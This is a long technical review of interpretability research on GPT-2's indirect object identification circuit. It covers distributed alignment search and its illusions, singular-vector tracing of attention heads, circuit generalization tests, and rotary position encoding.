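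Their example is correct but very different from this case. The average logit difference on these prompts is about 3.3, so a reduction of 46.7% is roughly 1.5 logits. Counting switched answers has the opposite weakness, because it can miss a real contribution too small to change the answer on its own.

Wu and colleagues' own results show this. They repeated the search in many places and scored about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP, close to the original figures. The attention output of layer 8 scored about 48%, but each head in that layer scored 0% on its own, including the S-inhibition heads 8.6 and 8.10, which together scored less than 20%. They conclude that the heads carry the information jointly. They may be right, but individual heads would score low on this measure anyway. Reversing the position signal in all four S-inhibition heads lowers the logit difference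 by about 4.5, so a head that supplied a quarter of this effect would lower it by only about 1.1, which is rarely enough to switch the answer.

Wu and colleagues also found almost no information about the order at tokens before END. This is harder to reconcile with the relay, because the S-inhibition heads should be reading the order from S2. A direction trained across all 16 earlier tokens at layer 7 scored 3%, but heads 7.3 and 7.9 have already read from those tokens by then, so that test can affect only part of the relay. A single direction may also not be enough at S2, where Kissane and colleagues found different features for the two orders. Replacing the whole vector at S2 before layer 7 and measuring the logit difference would show whether either explanation is right.

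### What remains in dispute

The two groups agree on most of the measurements, and Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the later conference version of the original paper. They disagree about whether to describe the MLP as playing no part in relaying the order or as having two channels that cancel. Ordinary prompts can't distinguish these descriptions because the layer's output is the same under both.

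Makelov and colleagues concede that they have no definition of a true explanation, and they show that rotating the toy network's hidden values makes the mixed direction look like the natural one. They argue from plausibility that the MLP direction is illusory. A similar direction appears with random weights, and by their argument one should exist in every MLP between the heads that write a signal and those that read it. It would be strange if all these layers had learned pairs of channels that cancel almost exactly.

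That argument is convincing, but the account of the IOI circuit doesn't depend on it. If the MLP's channels cancel, the layer still passes no information about the order to the name movers in ordinary runs. Wu and colleagues reach the same practical conclusion from the layer's low score. The direction in the residual stream is different, since the S-inhibition heads write to it and the name movers read from it without any intervention.

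### Benchmark results for the two signals

*MIB* tested whether DAS and other methods could separate the position signal from the token signal within the S-inhibition heads' outputs. The table gives mean squared errors against the benchmark's linear prediction, so lower is better.

| Method | Position signal | Token signal |
|---|---|---|
| Best choice of whole heads | 2.45 | 2.82 |
| Learned selection of the vectors' own coordinates | 2.22 | 2.35 |
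| Learned selection of principal components | 2.24 | 2.33 |
| DAS | 2.20 | 2.08 |

Principal components are the directions along which the vectors vary most. DAS did best on both signals, but its advantage for position was tiny. Choosing among the existing coordinates worked almost as well, so these results give little reason to think that position needs specially learned directions in the heads' outputs. The benchmark also let DAS use 32 dimensions for each signal, so the results support the claim that the position signal is separable, but not the stronger claim that it occupies one direction.

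DAS helped more with the token signal. A patch with no effect should score 2.4 or more. DAS scored 2.08, while patching whole heads scored 2.82. This is the better evidence that the token signal can be separated from position, although the margin is small.

### Maps that are too flexible

DAS assumes that the information lies along straight directions. More generally, a researcher could transform a vector with any invertible function, swap some of the resulting numbers between two prompts, and transform the vector back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, for any algorithm and any network that solves the task, some invertible function matches the two. Without limits on the function, such tests therefore can't show which algorithm the network uses.

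The main assumptions are that different prompts never produce identical hidden vectors and that every answer can be produced from some hidden vector. The function can then work like a lookup table. It identifies the prompt from its vector, stores the algorithm's value for that prompt, and maps each swapped combination back to a vector that happens to produce the required answer, even if the network itself never computes or uses the stored value.

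Sutter and colleagues tested this on IOI with Pythia models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the repeated name came first or second. With a flexible function, they matched the algorithm perfectly to models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer function matched the algorithm to it almost perfectly throughout training, including before the first step. Linear functions followed the model's ability more closely, though they sometimes scored higher than the model.

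The flexible functions failed on names that hadn't appeared in training, apparently because they had learned facts about particular names rather than a general code for order. Testing on new names is therefore a useful safeguard, and the direction in GPT-2's residual stream passed that test. A single direction is also much less able than a flexible function to fit a spurious solution. When Makelov and colleagues trained DAS on only two names in one template, it overfit, but even on its training prompts it found only weak effects in layers far from layer 8.

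Requiring linearity may not be much of a limitation. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), researchers knew of no pretrained large language model that stored a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do. However, in a competition based on *MIB*, one team made significant gains in locating variables by using low-dimensional and non-linear projections (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025). The benchmark's private IOI test set uses new names and objects, which makes it harder for a flexible method to succeed by memorising.

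A direction can mislead even if it is linear and works on new names. The direction in the layer-8 MLP was linear and one-dimensional, and it worked on unseen names and an unseen template. The comparison with replacing the whole layer showed that it was misleading, as did the evidence that the MLP hardly writes the order to the residual stream in ordinary runs.

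## Tracing the signal through the weights that match queries to keys

The misleading direction in the layer-8 MLP came from a search that rewarded any direction that changed the model's answer. Researchers can instead get candidate directions from the attention heads' weights, without tuning the directions to the IOI task.

### What the weights allow

Leaving out the biases, the score that a head gives to source position $j$ from reading position $i$ is

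$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i\, W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top}}{8}$$

The matrix $W_{QK}$ is 768 by 768, but its rank is at most 64 because it is the product of a 768-by-64 matrix and a 64-by-768 matrix. Head 9.9's attention scores can therefore depend on at most 64 independent directions at END and 64 at each source position. The output of a head that writes at END also varies in only 64 dimensions, so that head can change 9.9's query directly only where the two 64-dimensional subspaces overlap.

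The subspaces of two heads almost always overlap somewhat. Yamagiwa and colleagues measure this overlap as the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between the subspaces, which ranges from 0 to 64. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space would score $64^2/768 \approx 5.3$ on average. So the weights seldom rule out a link between two heads, but they show which links are unusually strong. The 20 strongest links into queries in GPT-2 small include those from S-inhibition head 8.10 to name mover 9.6 and to the backup heads 10.1 and 10.6.

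Singular value decomposition splits the matrix into separate channels:

$$W_{QK} = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top} \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad x_i\, W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top} = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\, (x_i \cdot u_k)(x_j \cdot v_k)$$

Each $u_k$ is a direction at the reading position, $v_k$ is its partner at the source position, and the singular value $\sigma_k$ is the strength of the pair. The $u$ directions are perpendicular to one another, as are the $v$ directions. This split needs no labels, unlike the split by names and order that Makelov and colleagues used for the keys.

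A pair of singular vectors contributes to the attention score only if the query token's vector has a component along one and the key token's vector has a component along the other. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes a similar case with learned weight components instead of singular vectors. One query component was strongly active on forms of "to be", but at some of them it made no difference to the output. It can direct attention to an earlier token only when that token activates a matching key component.

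### A two-dimensional example

Take an invented head with two dimensions and the matrix

$$W_{QK} = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 8 \\ -4 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its decomposition is $\sigma_1 = 10$ with $u_1 = (1, 0)$ and $v_1 = (0.6, 0.8)$, and $\sigma_2 = 5$ with $u_2 = (0, 1)$ and $v_2 = (-0.8, 0.6)$. Suppose a token's component along $v_1$ is positive for names, and its component along $v_2$ is negative for the first name to appear and positive for the second. Let the vector at END be $(1, -1)$. Its first entry raises the attention score for both names, and its second entry raises the score for the first name and lowers it for the second.

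| Token | Vector | Added by pair 1 | Added by pair 2 | Total before dividing by 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | (1.4, 0.2) | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| John | (−0.2, 1.4) | 10 | −5 | 5 |
| store | (−0.6, −0.8) | −10 | 0 | −10 |

With only these three tokens, Mary gets 0.75 of the attention and John gets 0.22. If we delete pair 1, Mary's share falls to 0.55, but she still gets 3.5 times as much as John. If we delete pair 2, her share falls to 0.48 and John's rises to 0.48. Both pairs increase the head's attention to Mary, but only pair 2, which has the smaller singular value, makes it attend to her more than to John. Changing the vector at END to $(1, 1)$ would make the head attend more to John than to Mary without changing any key.

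### Channels from the S-inhibition heads

Merullo and colleagues decomposed the sending head's output matrix, $W_{OV}$, instead of the receiving head's QK matrix. Each of the 64 components writes only multiples of one fixed vector, so it passes on a single number at each position. They scored how strongly each component of the S-inhibition heads feeds the QK matrix of head 9.9. In head 8.6, one component scored five standard deviations above the average. Each of the other three S-inhibition heads also had one dominant component.

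They then deleted single components from the weights, ran the model on IOI prompts, and measured an "inhibition score", which is head 9.9's attention to IO minus its attention to S1. Deleting the dominant component of one head generally lowered this score by 7 to 14%, except in head 7.3, where it had little effect. Keeping only the dominant component of each S-inhibition head lowered the score from about 0.7 to 0.3, while keeping only the component with the largest singular value in each head lowered it to 0.04. As in the toy example, the strongest component overall isn't necessarily the one that matters for the task.

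Merullo and colleagues also patched these channels between minimally different IOI prompts, which reduced the logit difference by 97.5% and switched the answer in 35% of cases. These figures are a little below the 111.5% and 45.1% that Makelov and colleagues obtained with their gradient direction, though the two studies used different prompts. So a few directions taken from the weights carry most of the position signal.

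Merullo and colleagues cite the 97.5% as evidence that the patch didn't create the effect, and compare it with a baseline of −8%. That baseline comes from replacing the whole layer-8 MLP, which doesn't pass on the name order at all, so any working channel would score higher. A better argument is that the S-inhibition heads use these channels in ordinary runs, writing values with opposite signs depending on whether the repeated name comes first or second.

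A strong link in the weights can also be irrelevant to a task. Merullo and colleagues searched for other heads that feed head 9.9 and found a particularly strong link from one component of head 8.3. In 84 pairs of short texts, 8.3 attended much more to a noun that suited the verb, such as "pork" after "eating", than to one that didn't. Scaling its component changed the inhibition score on IOI prompts but, unlike scaling an S-inhibition component, didn't control whether 9.9 avoided the first name or the second. Deleting the component lowered the score by less than 0.01, so 9.9 hardly depends on it in this task.

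### Longer lists

A single number is enough to choose between two names. To see what happens with more candidates, Merullo and colleagues built a "laundry list" task. One sentence lists several objects to buy, the next mentions all but one of them in a different order, and the model has to supply the missing object. They made 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20.

Scaling one component could no longer direct head 9.9's attention to every object, and mostly moved it to the first or last. The researchers then varied three components at once, one each from heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, setting each to values from −100 to 100 in steps of 10. The resulting space divided into wedge-shaped regions, each of which directed 9.9's attention to one position in the list. Each added object took up a new region, and at around nine or ten objects the regions became small and began to break up.

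Setting the three components to a region that matched the correct answer raised accuracy from 64% to 86% for three objects. For eight objects, accuracy rose to about 51%, roughly what the unaltered model achieves with four. The researchers had to know the answer's position in the list to choose the region, so the experiment shows what the channel can convey but not what the model writes into it without intervention.

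Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model fails on longer lists because this space becomes crowded. This may be true for long lists, but the model also fails on 36% of three-object lists, where the regions are clearly separated. Those errors more likely arise because earlier heads write the wrong values. The model also tends to predict the last object whether or not it is correct.

### Tracing IOI in a single pass

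Merullo and colleagues started from links that Wang and colleagues had already found. Franco and Crovella wanted to find the links themselves, using one ordinary run per prompt and no counterfactual inputs. Their procedure works backwards from the three name movers:

1. Choose a head that gives more than half of its attention to one source token, other than the first token of the text.
2. Split its score for that token into 64 terms, one for each pair of singular vectors. Discard the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less. The remaining terms are all positive.
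3. Measure how much each earlier head wrote along the remaining directions, at the reading position and at the source. Keep the smallest set of heads that accounts for 70% of the total.
4. Repeat the process for each of those heads that also concentrates its attention on one token.

The test used 256 IOI prompts with 106 different names. The second step usually left no more than 20 terms, and often two or three. In one case, head 8.6 had a score of 28.1 and an attention weight of about 0.83, and roughly six terms accounted for the score. Scores were similarly sparse on 256 unrelated text excerpts, so the sparsity isn't specific to IOI.

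Franco and Crovella first used all 64 directions to look for heads that influence 9.9 at END. Many heads appeared to matter, and the known S-inhibition heads didn't stand out. When they discarded all but the selected directions, the S-inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 stood out.

The trace showed that heads in very early layers write the features of the IO token that the name movers respond to. The size of the component along 9.9's key directions clearly separated names from other words. But a feature shared by all names works like pair 1 in the toy example and can't make a head prefer "Mary" to "John".

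After the trace was filtered to its most frequent links, 52% of the remaining heads were in the published circuit, and the trace recovered 69% of the circuit's heads. Franco and Crovella also tested links by removing or strengthening a signal, using random singular directions as the control. Nearly every removal made the model worse at the task, and strengthening the same signal made it better. These interventions changed the residual stream very little, with a cosine similarity between the altered and original versions that was generally above 0.999.

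The method is limited because it explains only the score of the token that gets the attention. If an S-inhibition head shifts head 9.9's attention towards "Mary" only by lowering John's score, Mary's score doesn't change and the trace can't detect this effect.

### Including the competing tokens

Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, took the other tokens into account. They looked for low-dimensional features that cause a head to attend to a token, meaning that it would not have done so if earlier components hadn't written them. Franco and Crovella, in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, a poster on this work, define "relative attention" as a token's score minus the average score of all the other tokens:

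$$c_{ij} = s_{ij} - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{m \ne j} s_{im}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens the head can attend to. Lowering John's score now increases the relative attention to Mary. The measure is also linear, so it can be divided exactly among directions and components.

In the toy example, before dividing by 8, Mary's relative attention is $15 - (5 - 10)/2 = 17.5$. Pair 1 contributes 10 and pair 2 contributes 7.5. Pair 1 gets the larger share even though it doesn't distinguish the two names, because the average counts "store" and "John" equally. This is reasonable for explaining why the head attends to Mary at all, but it doesn't explain why the head chooses Mary over John.

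The method also detected "control signals" that direct attention to the first token of the text. In GPT-2 on IOI prompts, these signals are at the source token, which fits Ran-Milo and colleagues' finding that the first token's key draws attention to it. In Gemma-2 2B, a larger model from Google, they are at the reading position.

### ACC++ and the features at the names

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* uses a method called ACC++, after "attention-causal communication". Franco and colleagues made two main changes to the 2025 method. They consider every combination of an earlier component and a singular direction separately, and use the actual softmax instead of relative attention. They rank these signals by their estimated effect on the attention weight, then remove them one by one until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals form the explanation.

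For IOI, the threshold is 2.5 divided by the number of available tokens, or about 0.18 at the end of a 14-token prompt. They remove a source signal from every source token at once, so competing names lose it too. In models with rotary embeddings, they also transform the vectors so that one QK matrix per head is enough. This let them trace IOI in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B.

The table compares the average size of the IOI circuits with that of circuits from the 2025 method. The last column gives the share of signals for which an automatically written description passed a statistical test.

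| Model | Nodes: 2025 method → ACC++ | Links: 2025 method → ACC++ | Signals with a usable description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 → 85 | 639 → 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 123 → 76 | 354 → 147 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 → 87 | 7,086 → 215 | 31% |

One language model proposed each of these descriptions from the 40 text excerpts in which the signal was strongest. A second model then judged whether the description fitted 20 of those excerpts and 20 random ones. For GPT-2, the second model's median accuracy was 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. A description that passes this test is better than chance, but it may still be vague or partly wrong.

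The results at the source positions help show what the keys of the early names contain. In one IO-first prompt, with "Justin" as the indirect object, five MLPs and head 0.8 wrote a "proper noun" feature at the "Justin" token. A matching feature at "to" increased the attention from heads 9.9 and 10.0 to "Justin". The same MLPs also marked the indirect object as a proper noun in an S-first prompt.

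In that S-first prompt, "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads also wrote a feature at "Kelly" that was automatically described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 wrote the matching feature at "to", and 9.9 attended to "Kelly". These four heads are the most specific candidates so far for the source of the place information in a name mover's key. Their effect also supports Kissane and colleagues' finding that the relay can raise attention to the right name instead of just lowering attention to the wrong one.

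Many of the excerpts behind this description come from computer code, such as a second function argument or a variable "y" that follows "x". Most of the published examples have no "and" between the two items, so "place" in the signal from 8.6 to 9.9 seems to mean being second in a more general sense. This is consistent with the evidence that "and" matters in layers 5 and 6, because earlier heads could use the word to recognise a pair of names and later heads could then use a general label for the second member. That is an inference from one signal in one prompt, and the strongest excerpts may not be typical of how the model uses the signal.

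### The two name orders

Franco and colleagues traced circuits for 3,000 prompts, 100 for each combination of the 15 templates and two name orders. They grouped the circuits by how many links and singular directions they shared. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups, one for each name order, and the wording of the template made little difference. Pythia's circuits mostly grouped by wording instead, and Gemma's didn't group clearly by either.

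To see what separates GPT-2's groups, Franco and colleagues picked the most typical circuit in each and added up the signals entering each head. At the query of head 9.9, the totals for S-first and IO-first prompts had a negative cosine similarity, so they pointed in broadly opposite directions. The researchers interpret this as two mechanisms, one that identifies the second item of a pair in S-first prompts and one that relies on more general structural cues in IO-first prompts.

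A single mechanism can produce opposite queries. The position signal would do so along one direction, with a positive value for one order and a negative value for the other, as the channel from head 8.10 does.

If the keys also contained only an order component with opposite signs, their totals would be opposite too. Instead, the cosine similarity at the source was close to zero. This could mean that the keys contain unrelated features in the two orders. It could also mean that they share one feature, such as "proper noun", and differ in the sign of another. Let $n$ be the shared feature and $\pm d$ the order component, perpendicular to $n$. Then

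$$\cos(n + d,\; n - d) = \frac{\lVert n \rVert^2 - \lVert d \rVert^2}{\lVert n \rVert^2 + \lVert d \rVert^2}$$

which is zero when the two are equally long. Comparing the source signals one at a time, instead of their totals, would distinguish these possibilities. The descriptions favour different features, since nothing labelled "first item" appeared at "Justin", but they come from a language model and from one prompt per order.

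Similar differences appear between languages. Franco and colleagues traced IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese through mGPT, a multilingual model. The circuits used mostly the same heads and MLPs in every language, but fell into groups first by name order and then by language. Heads with the same role can therefore receive different signals, which a comparison of heads alone would miss.

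### Do singular vectors match features?

All these methods assume that singular vectors are good candidates for the features a head reads. This assumption is open to doubt because singular vectors must be perpendicular to one another and meaningful features needn't be.

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, studied when singular vectors should match features. They trained a toy model that had to store 20 features in 10 dimensions while one attention head learned to respond to a single pair of features. After training, the head's matrix had only one large singular value, and its singular vectors lined up with that pair. The two features had also become perpendicular to all the others. In a larger version with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head learned 20 pairs, and its singular vectors lined up with those too.

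They also proved what happens in the single-pair case when features overlap. Let $x_1$ be the feature that the head needs at the reading position, and let $X$ be the matrix whose columns are all the features there. The head then learns the direction

$$u_1 \propto (X X^{\top})^{-1} x_1$$

This equals the feature's direction if the features are spread evenly through the space, but not in general. For example, if the relevant feature is $(1, 0)$ and the only other feature is $(0.8, 0.6)$, the formula gives $u_1 \propto (0.6, -0.8)$, which is 53 degrees from the relevant feature and perpendicular to the other. The head reads the part of the relevant feature that the other doesn't share. So even a perfectly trained head can have a singular vector that differs from the direction in which earlier components write the feature.

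If two singular values are equal, the decomposition isn't unique either, because any rotation within those two dimensions works equally well. The toy model also has only one head, whereas 144 heads share GPT-2's residual stream, so a set of features that is perpendicular for one head may not suit the others.

Alignment implies that a few pairs of singular vectors should account for most of an attention score. The researchers tested this in real models and found it in GPT-2 and Pythia. But a feature spread over three singular vectors would also give a sparse score, and Franco and Crovella had themselves suggested in 2024 that features are more likely to be combinations of a few singular vectors than to match them one to one. A singular direction is therefore a good place to look for a feature, but establishing what that direction represents requires separate evidence.

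### Removal compared with patching

ACC++ shows that a head would attend differently if certain signals were missing from its input, but it calculates this for one head at a time, with everything else fixed. To check the effect on the model's answer, Franco and colleagues also removed or strengthened signals while the model was running. This changed IOI performance more than doing the same with random signals, although the altered vectors were nearly identical to the originals.

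Removal and path patching can give different results without either being wrong. A "proper noun" feature is also present at "Alice" and "Bob", so patching from a three-name prompt replaces it with much the same thing and has no effect. When ACC++ deletes the feature, attention to the name falls. The same applies to head 2.8, which reads the verb of giving, because the verb doesn't change in the three-name prompts. The 48% of heads in the 2024 trace that aren't in the published circuit may therefore include many that matter for the task but don't carry information about the repetition.

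By the same reasoning, researchers need to compare at least two prompts to find which signals in a trace depend on the repeated name. They could take the outputs of the four heads that write at "Kelly" from a prompt with the early names swapped, and patch them only into the key of head 9.9. If those outputs carry place information, the head's attention should shift away from "Kelly".

A signal's absence from a trace is also weak evidence that the head doesn't use it. The search stops as soon as attention falls below the threshold, so other active signals may be missing from the trace. The traces don't continue backwards through MLPs either, so they don't show how the five MLPs write "proper noun" at "Justin".

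### What averaging hides

Averaging a signal over prompts can hide it completely if its sign depends on the order of the names. If the order component of the query is $e$ in half of the prompts and $-e$ in the other half, its average is zero, although it affects attention in every prompt. Wang and colleagues averaged logit differences instead of signals, so their effects didn't cancel like this. But a link that matters in only one order would still look weaker than it is in that order.

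Frequency thresholds have a similar effect. The 2024 trace left out links that appeared fewer than 65 times in 256 prompts. If the 15 templates were equally common, a link that the model used in every prompt from three of them would appear about 51 times and be left out.

Tracing each prompt separately avoids these problems but can exaggerate differences. ACC++ counts a link as present or absent, so a small change in one attention weight can add or remove a link, along with everything upstream of it. This is unlikely to explain the clean split between name orders in GPT-2, since the split holds across 15 templates. Differences between individual circuits are less reliable, particularly in Gemma, where the circuits form no clear groups.

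## Where the account holds: other prompts and other models

When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average, the 26 remaining heads recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference, falling 0.46 short of 3.56. But recovery alone is a weak test, because a circuit half this size came within about 0.1 of the full model. The smaller circuit consisted of the name movers, S-inhibition heads and previous token heads, with two induction heads and two duplicate token heads.

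A circuit can also score well while missing half of the mechanism. If a model ran two identical circuits in parallel, and either was enough, a researcher who found only one would get a perfect score. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same set of heads $K$ from the circuit $C$ and from the full model $M$, and compared the average logit differences $F$ that remained:

$$\text{incompleteness} = |F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

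Removing random sets or whole classes of heads produced only a small gap, and the smaller circuit did clearly worse on these tests. But a search for the most damaging sets, adding one head at a time, produced a gap of 3.09, which is 87% of the normal logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. A gap of 3.09 is a worst case and isn't typical, but it shows that the diagram can't be used to predict what the model does after every combination of removals.

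### Repeating both names

If the circuit only avoided repeated names, GPT-2 small should have no preference when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives her something. The logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model ranked John above Mary in 23.4% of cases, compared with 0.7% on ordinary prompts. Adding a sentence about John raised the logit difference slightly above its ordinary level, to 3.64, so added text alone doesn't explain the drop.

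The prediction is half right. A second "Mary" does weaken the preference, but the model still chooses her about three times out of four.

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran both the published circuit and the full model on prompts that mention the IO name one, two or three times. They used 200 prompts of each kind.

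| Mentions of IO | Full model | Published circuit | Circuit with added edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

Nainani and colleagues also say that the model picks Mary over John about 89% of the time with two mentions. That figure matches the relative probability implied by a logit difference of 2.12, so it isn't comparable with the 23.4% above, which is a percentage of prompts.

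The published circuit outperforms the model it is supposed to explain, and the extra mentions barely affect it. Nainani and colleagues traced this effect, which they call "S2 Hacking", to the way researchers evaluate circuits. The circuit diagram includes duplicate token and induction heads only at S2, so the evaluation replaces their outputs at every other position with averages. At the second "Mary", those averages remove the information that her name is repeated. That leaves only the repetition of "John", so the circuit avoids predicting "John".

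In the full model, heads 3.0, 5.5, 5.9 and 8.6 respond about equally to the repetitions of "John" and "Mary". In the isolated circuit, they respond more to the repetition of "John", and 8.6 attends more than twice as much to the second "John" (S2) as to the second "Mary". S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 strongly favour S2 even in the full model, which may be why the full model still usually answers correctly.

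To repair the circuit, Nainani and colleagues restored the paths from the second "Mary" into the three duplicate token heads and the two previous token heads. This added 10 edges to the original 110, and a third mention required 10 more. The extended circuits recover 77% and 79% of the model's logit difference. They share all 26 heads with the original, but this was partly guaranteed because the researchers built them by extending it. Repeating the path patching gave better evidence of reuse, since the same name movers and S-inhibition heads had the largest effects.

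### Which repetition wins

It remains unclear why the model avoids John when both names are repeated. Nainani and colleagues found that it does better when Mary comes first, and they point to previous token head 2.2, which attends mostly to whichever name appeared first. But this attention seems likely to have the opposite effect. If head 2.2 attends mostly to Mary, the induction heads should detect her repeated name more easily, and the S-inhibition heads should then suppress it more. The researchers left the details to future work.

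A forum user tried a subtler repetition in 2026, using 128 matched pairs of prompts. The two people went to "Mary Park" in one prompt of each pair and to a park with a neutral name, such as "Cedar Park", in the other. The duplicate token heads responded to the extra "Mary" about as strongly as to a repeated subject, placing 0.53 to 0.57 of their attention on the first "Mary". Yet the logit difference fell by only 0.23 on average, and accuracy fell from 95.4% to 94.5%. The S-inhibition heads mostly kept attending to S2, though two of them shifted noticeably towards the extra "Mary".

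Detecting a repeated name is therefore not enough to suppress it, because the S-inhibition heads also have to attend to the position where it recurred. The drop is about a sixth of the one Nainani and colleagues measured when Mary was the subject of her own sentence. The key at the extra "Mary" can't reflect the word "Park", which comes later, so part of the difference may come from the words before the name, such as "went to". The heads might attend more to repeated names that appear where a subject would.

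They might also pick the most recent repeated name. In all these prompts, the last name before END is John. A prompt such as "John, who had just met Mary, gave a drink to" would distinguish between the two explanations.

The forum experiment involved no patching, so it shows where heads attend but not which of them cause the result. Its author couldn't explain why the negative name movers shifted towards the extra "Mary" more than the name movers did. A likely cause is that the negative name movers attend to tokens that match the name already written at END, as McDougall and colleagues found, so a second "Mary" gives them another match.

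### When a failure isn't a wrong name

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) looked for features that distinguish failed IOI prompts from successful ones. GPT-2 small solved 79.7% of the 300 prompts. It failed on 42 of the 45 prompts (93.3%) in which someone gave "the keys", compared with 7.5% of the prompts with the other seven objects.

In a sparse autoencoder for layer 8, the feature most associated with failure carried the label "cryptographic keys". It would be easy to conclude that the wrong sense of "keys" disrupts the circuit, but Moghadasi and Ghaderi ran three checks that count against this:

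- Deleting the feature didn't help. Accuracy on the keys prompts went from 6.7% to 4.4%.
- A classifier trained on the raw residual stream predicted failure as well as one trained on the top 100 features.
- Across five random sets of prompts, the failure rate for "the keys" stayed between 75% and 93.3%, but this feature ranked first in only one set.

The failures may not involve the choice between the names. Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted a prompt as solved only if the first word the model generated was the IO name. Wang and colleagues measured an average probability of only 49% for that name. After "gave the keys to", a word like "the" could easily come first even if the model still gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John". The logit difference on the 45 prompts would show whether the circuit fails there.

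Scoring can't explain every disagreement, though. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small ranks IO above S in only 57% of cases, whereas Wang and colleagues found 99.3%. Both figures come from the same comparison, so a difference in the prompts probably explains the gap.

### The same relay with the opposite message

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) asked whether the IOI heads also serve a task without names. Each prompt in their coloured-objects task lists three items, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one. A solved example comes first to show that the answer should be a colour. They used GPT-2 medium because GPT-2 small performs poorly on this task.

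The IOI circuit was reproduced in GPT-2 medium, which preferred the IO name on all 1,000 prompts tested. The negative name movers behaved differently, however. In GPT-2 small, they lower the score of the right answer. In GPT-2 medium, head 19.1, which had the largest direct effect of any head, attends to S2 and lowers the score of the repeated name.

In the coloured-objects task, the relay again starts with a repeated word. "Pencil" occurs in the list and again in the question, and duplicate token and induction heads detect the repetition at the second mention. Merullo and colleagues found that heads 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15, which they call "content gatherer" heads, then carry this information to the end of the prompt, mainly through their values, as the S-inhibition heads do in IOI. The signal directs the mover heads towards an item, whereas in IOI it directs them away from one.

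When the researchers blocked these heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about what the model would get by picking one of the three colours at random. Blocking random heads from the same layers left accuracy at 49.9%. Of the 32 heads that ranked in the top 2% for either task, 25 did so for both.

The inhibition heads are active in this task too, but they don't help because they spread their attention over all three colours and the answer to the solved example. Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads so that this part of the circuit behaved as it does in IOI, and accuracy rose to 93.7%. The result shows that the mover heads can respond to inhibition here. It doesn't show that the model could produce that signal on its own, because suppressing only the wrong colours requires information about which one is right.

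In this task, a phrase like "a blue pencil" puts the colour before the object, so the key at "blue" can't contain the information that it describes a pencil. The mover heads could find "blue" by its place in the list, if the relay carries the position where "pencil" first appeared. Alternatively, an earlier head could copy "blue" to the first "pencil", and the relay could carry the colour itself to the end. These options correspond to the position signal and the token signal, and the published experiments don't distinguish between them.

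A more recent comparison, *Beyond Patching* (2026), found less in common between IOI and coloured objects. It grouped 12 tasks in GPT-2 small by how similarly they depend on the model's heads and MLPs, and each of these two tasks ended up in its own group. Some components mattered for all 12 tasks, while specialised ones were concentrated in the attention heads of layers 7 to 11, where the S-inhibition heads and name movers are. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that the components shared between tasks in Gemma 2 2B and other models are mostly MLPs. The 78% overlap doesn't contradict these results, because it counts only attention heads and comes from a different model, but it isn't a general estimate of how much circuits share.

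### What rotary encoding changes

Models with rotary encoding rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, instead of adding a position vector at the input as GPT-2 does. *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* (2025) writes the product of the query at position $m$ and the key at position $n$ as

$$q_m^{\top} M_{n-m}\, k_n$$

The matrix $M_{n-m}$ rotates the $i$-th pair of dimensions by an angle of $(n-m)\theta_i$, so the formula depends only on the distance between the two tokens. Some models rotate only part of each vector. *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the other part as matching content regardless of position.

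A duplicate token head in a rotary model therefore has no position vector to copy from S1 to S2. But heads can still build a label such as "second name" from what they attended to earlier, for example by recording that "and" came just before the name.

Rotary encoding also changes what a swap can show. As explained earlier, exchanging both the keys and the values of the two early names can't change a GPT-2 head's output. In a rotary model, this is true only if researchers exchange the keys after rotation. If they do so before rotation, Mary's key moves from position 1 to position 3, and its distance from END shrinks from 12 tokens to 10. The product with the query changes by

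$$q_{13}^{\top}\,(M_{-10} - M_{-12})\,k_{\text{Mary}}$$

This turns the key by two radians (about 115 degrees) in a pair of dimensions with $\theta = 1$, but by only about one degree, which hardly matters, in a pair with $\theta = 0.01$. Each key keeps its own content and value, so any change in attention after this swap must come from the rotation. The swap is therefore a useful test here, although it is uninformative in GPT-2.

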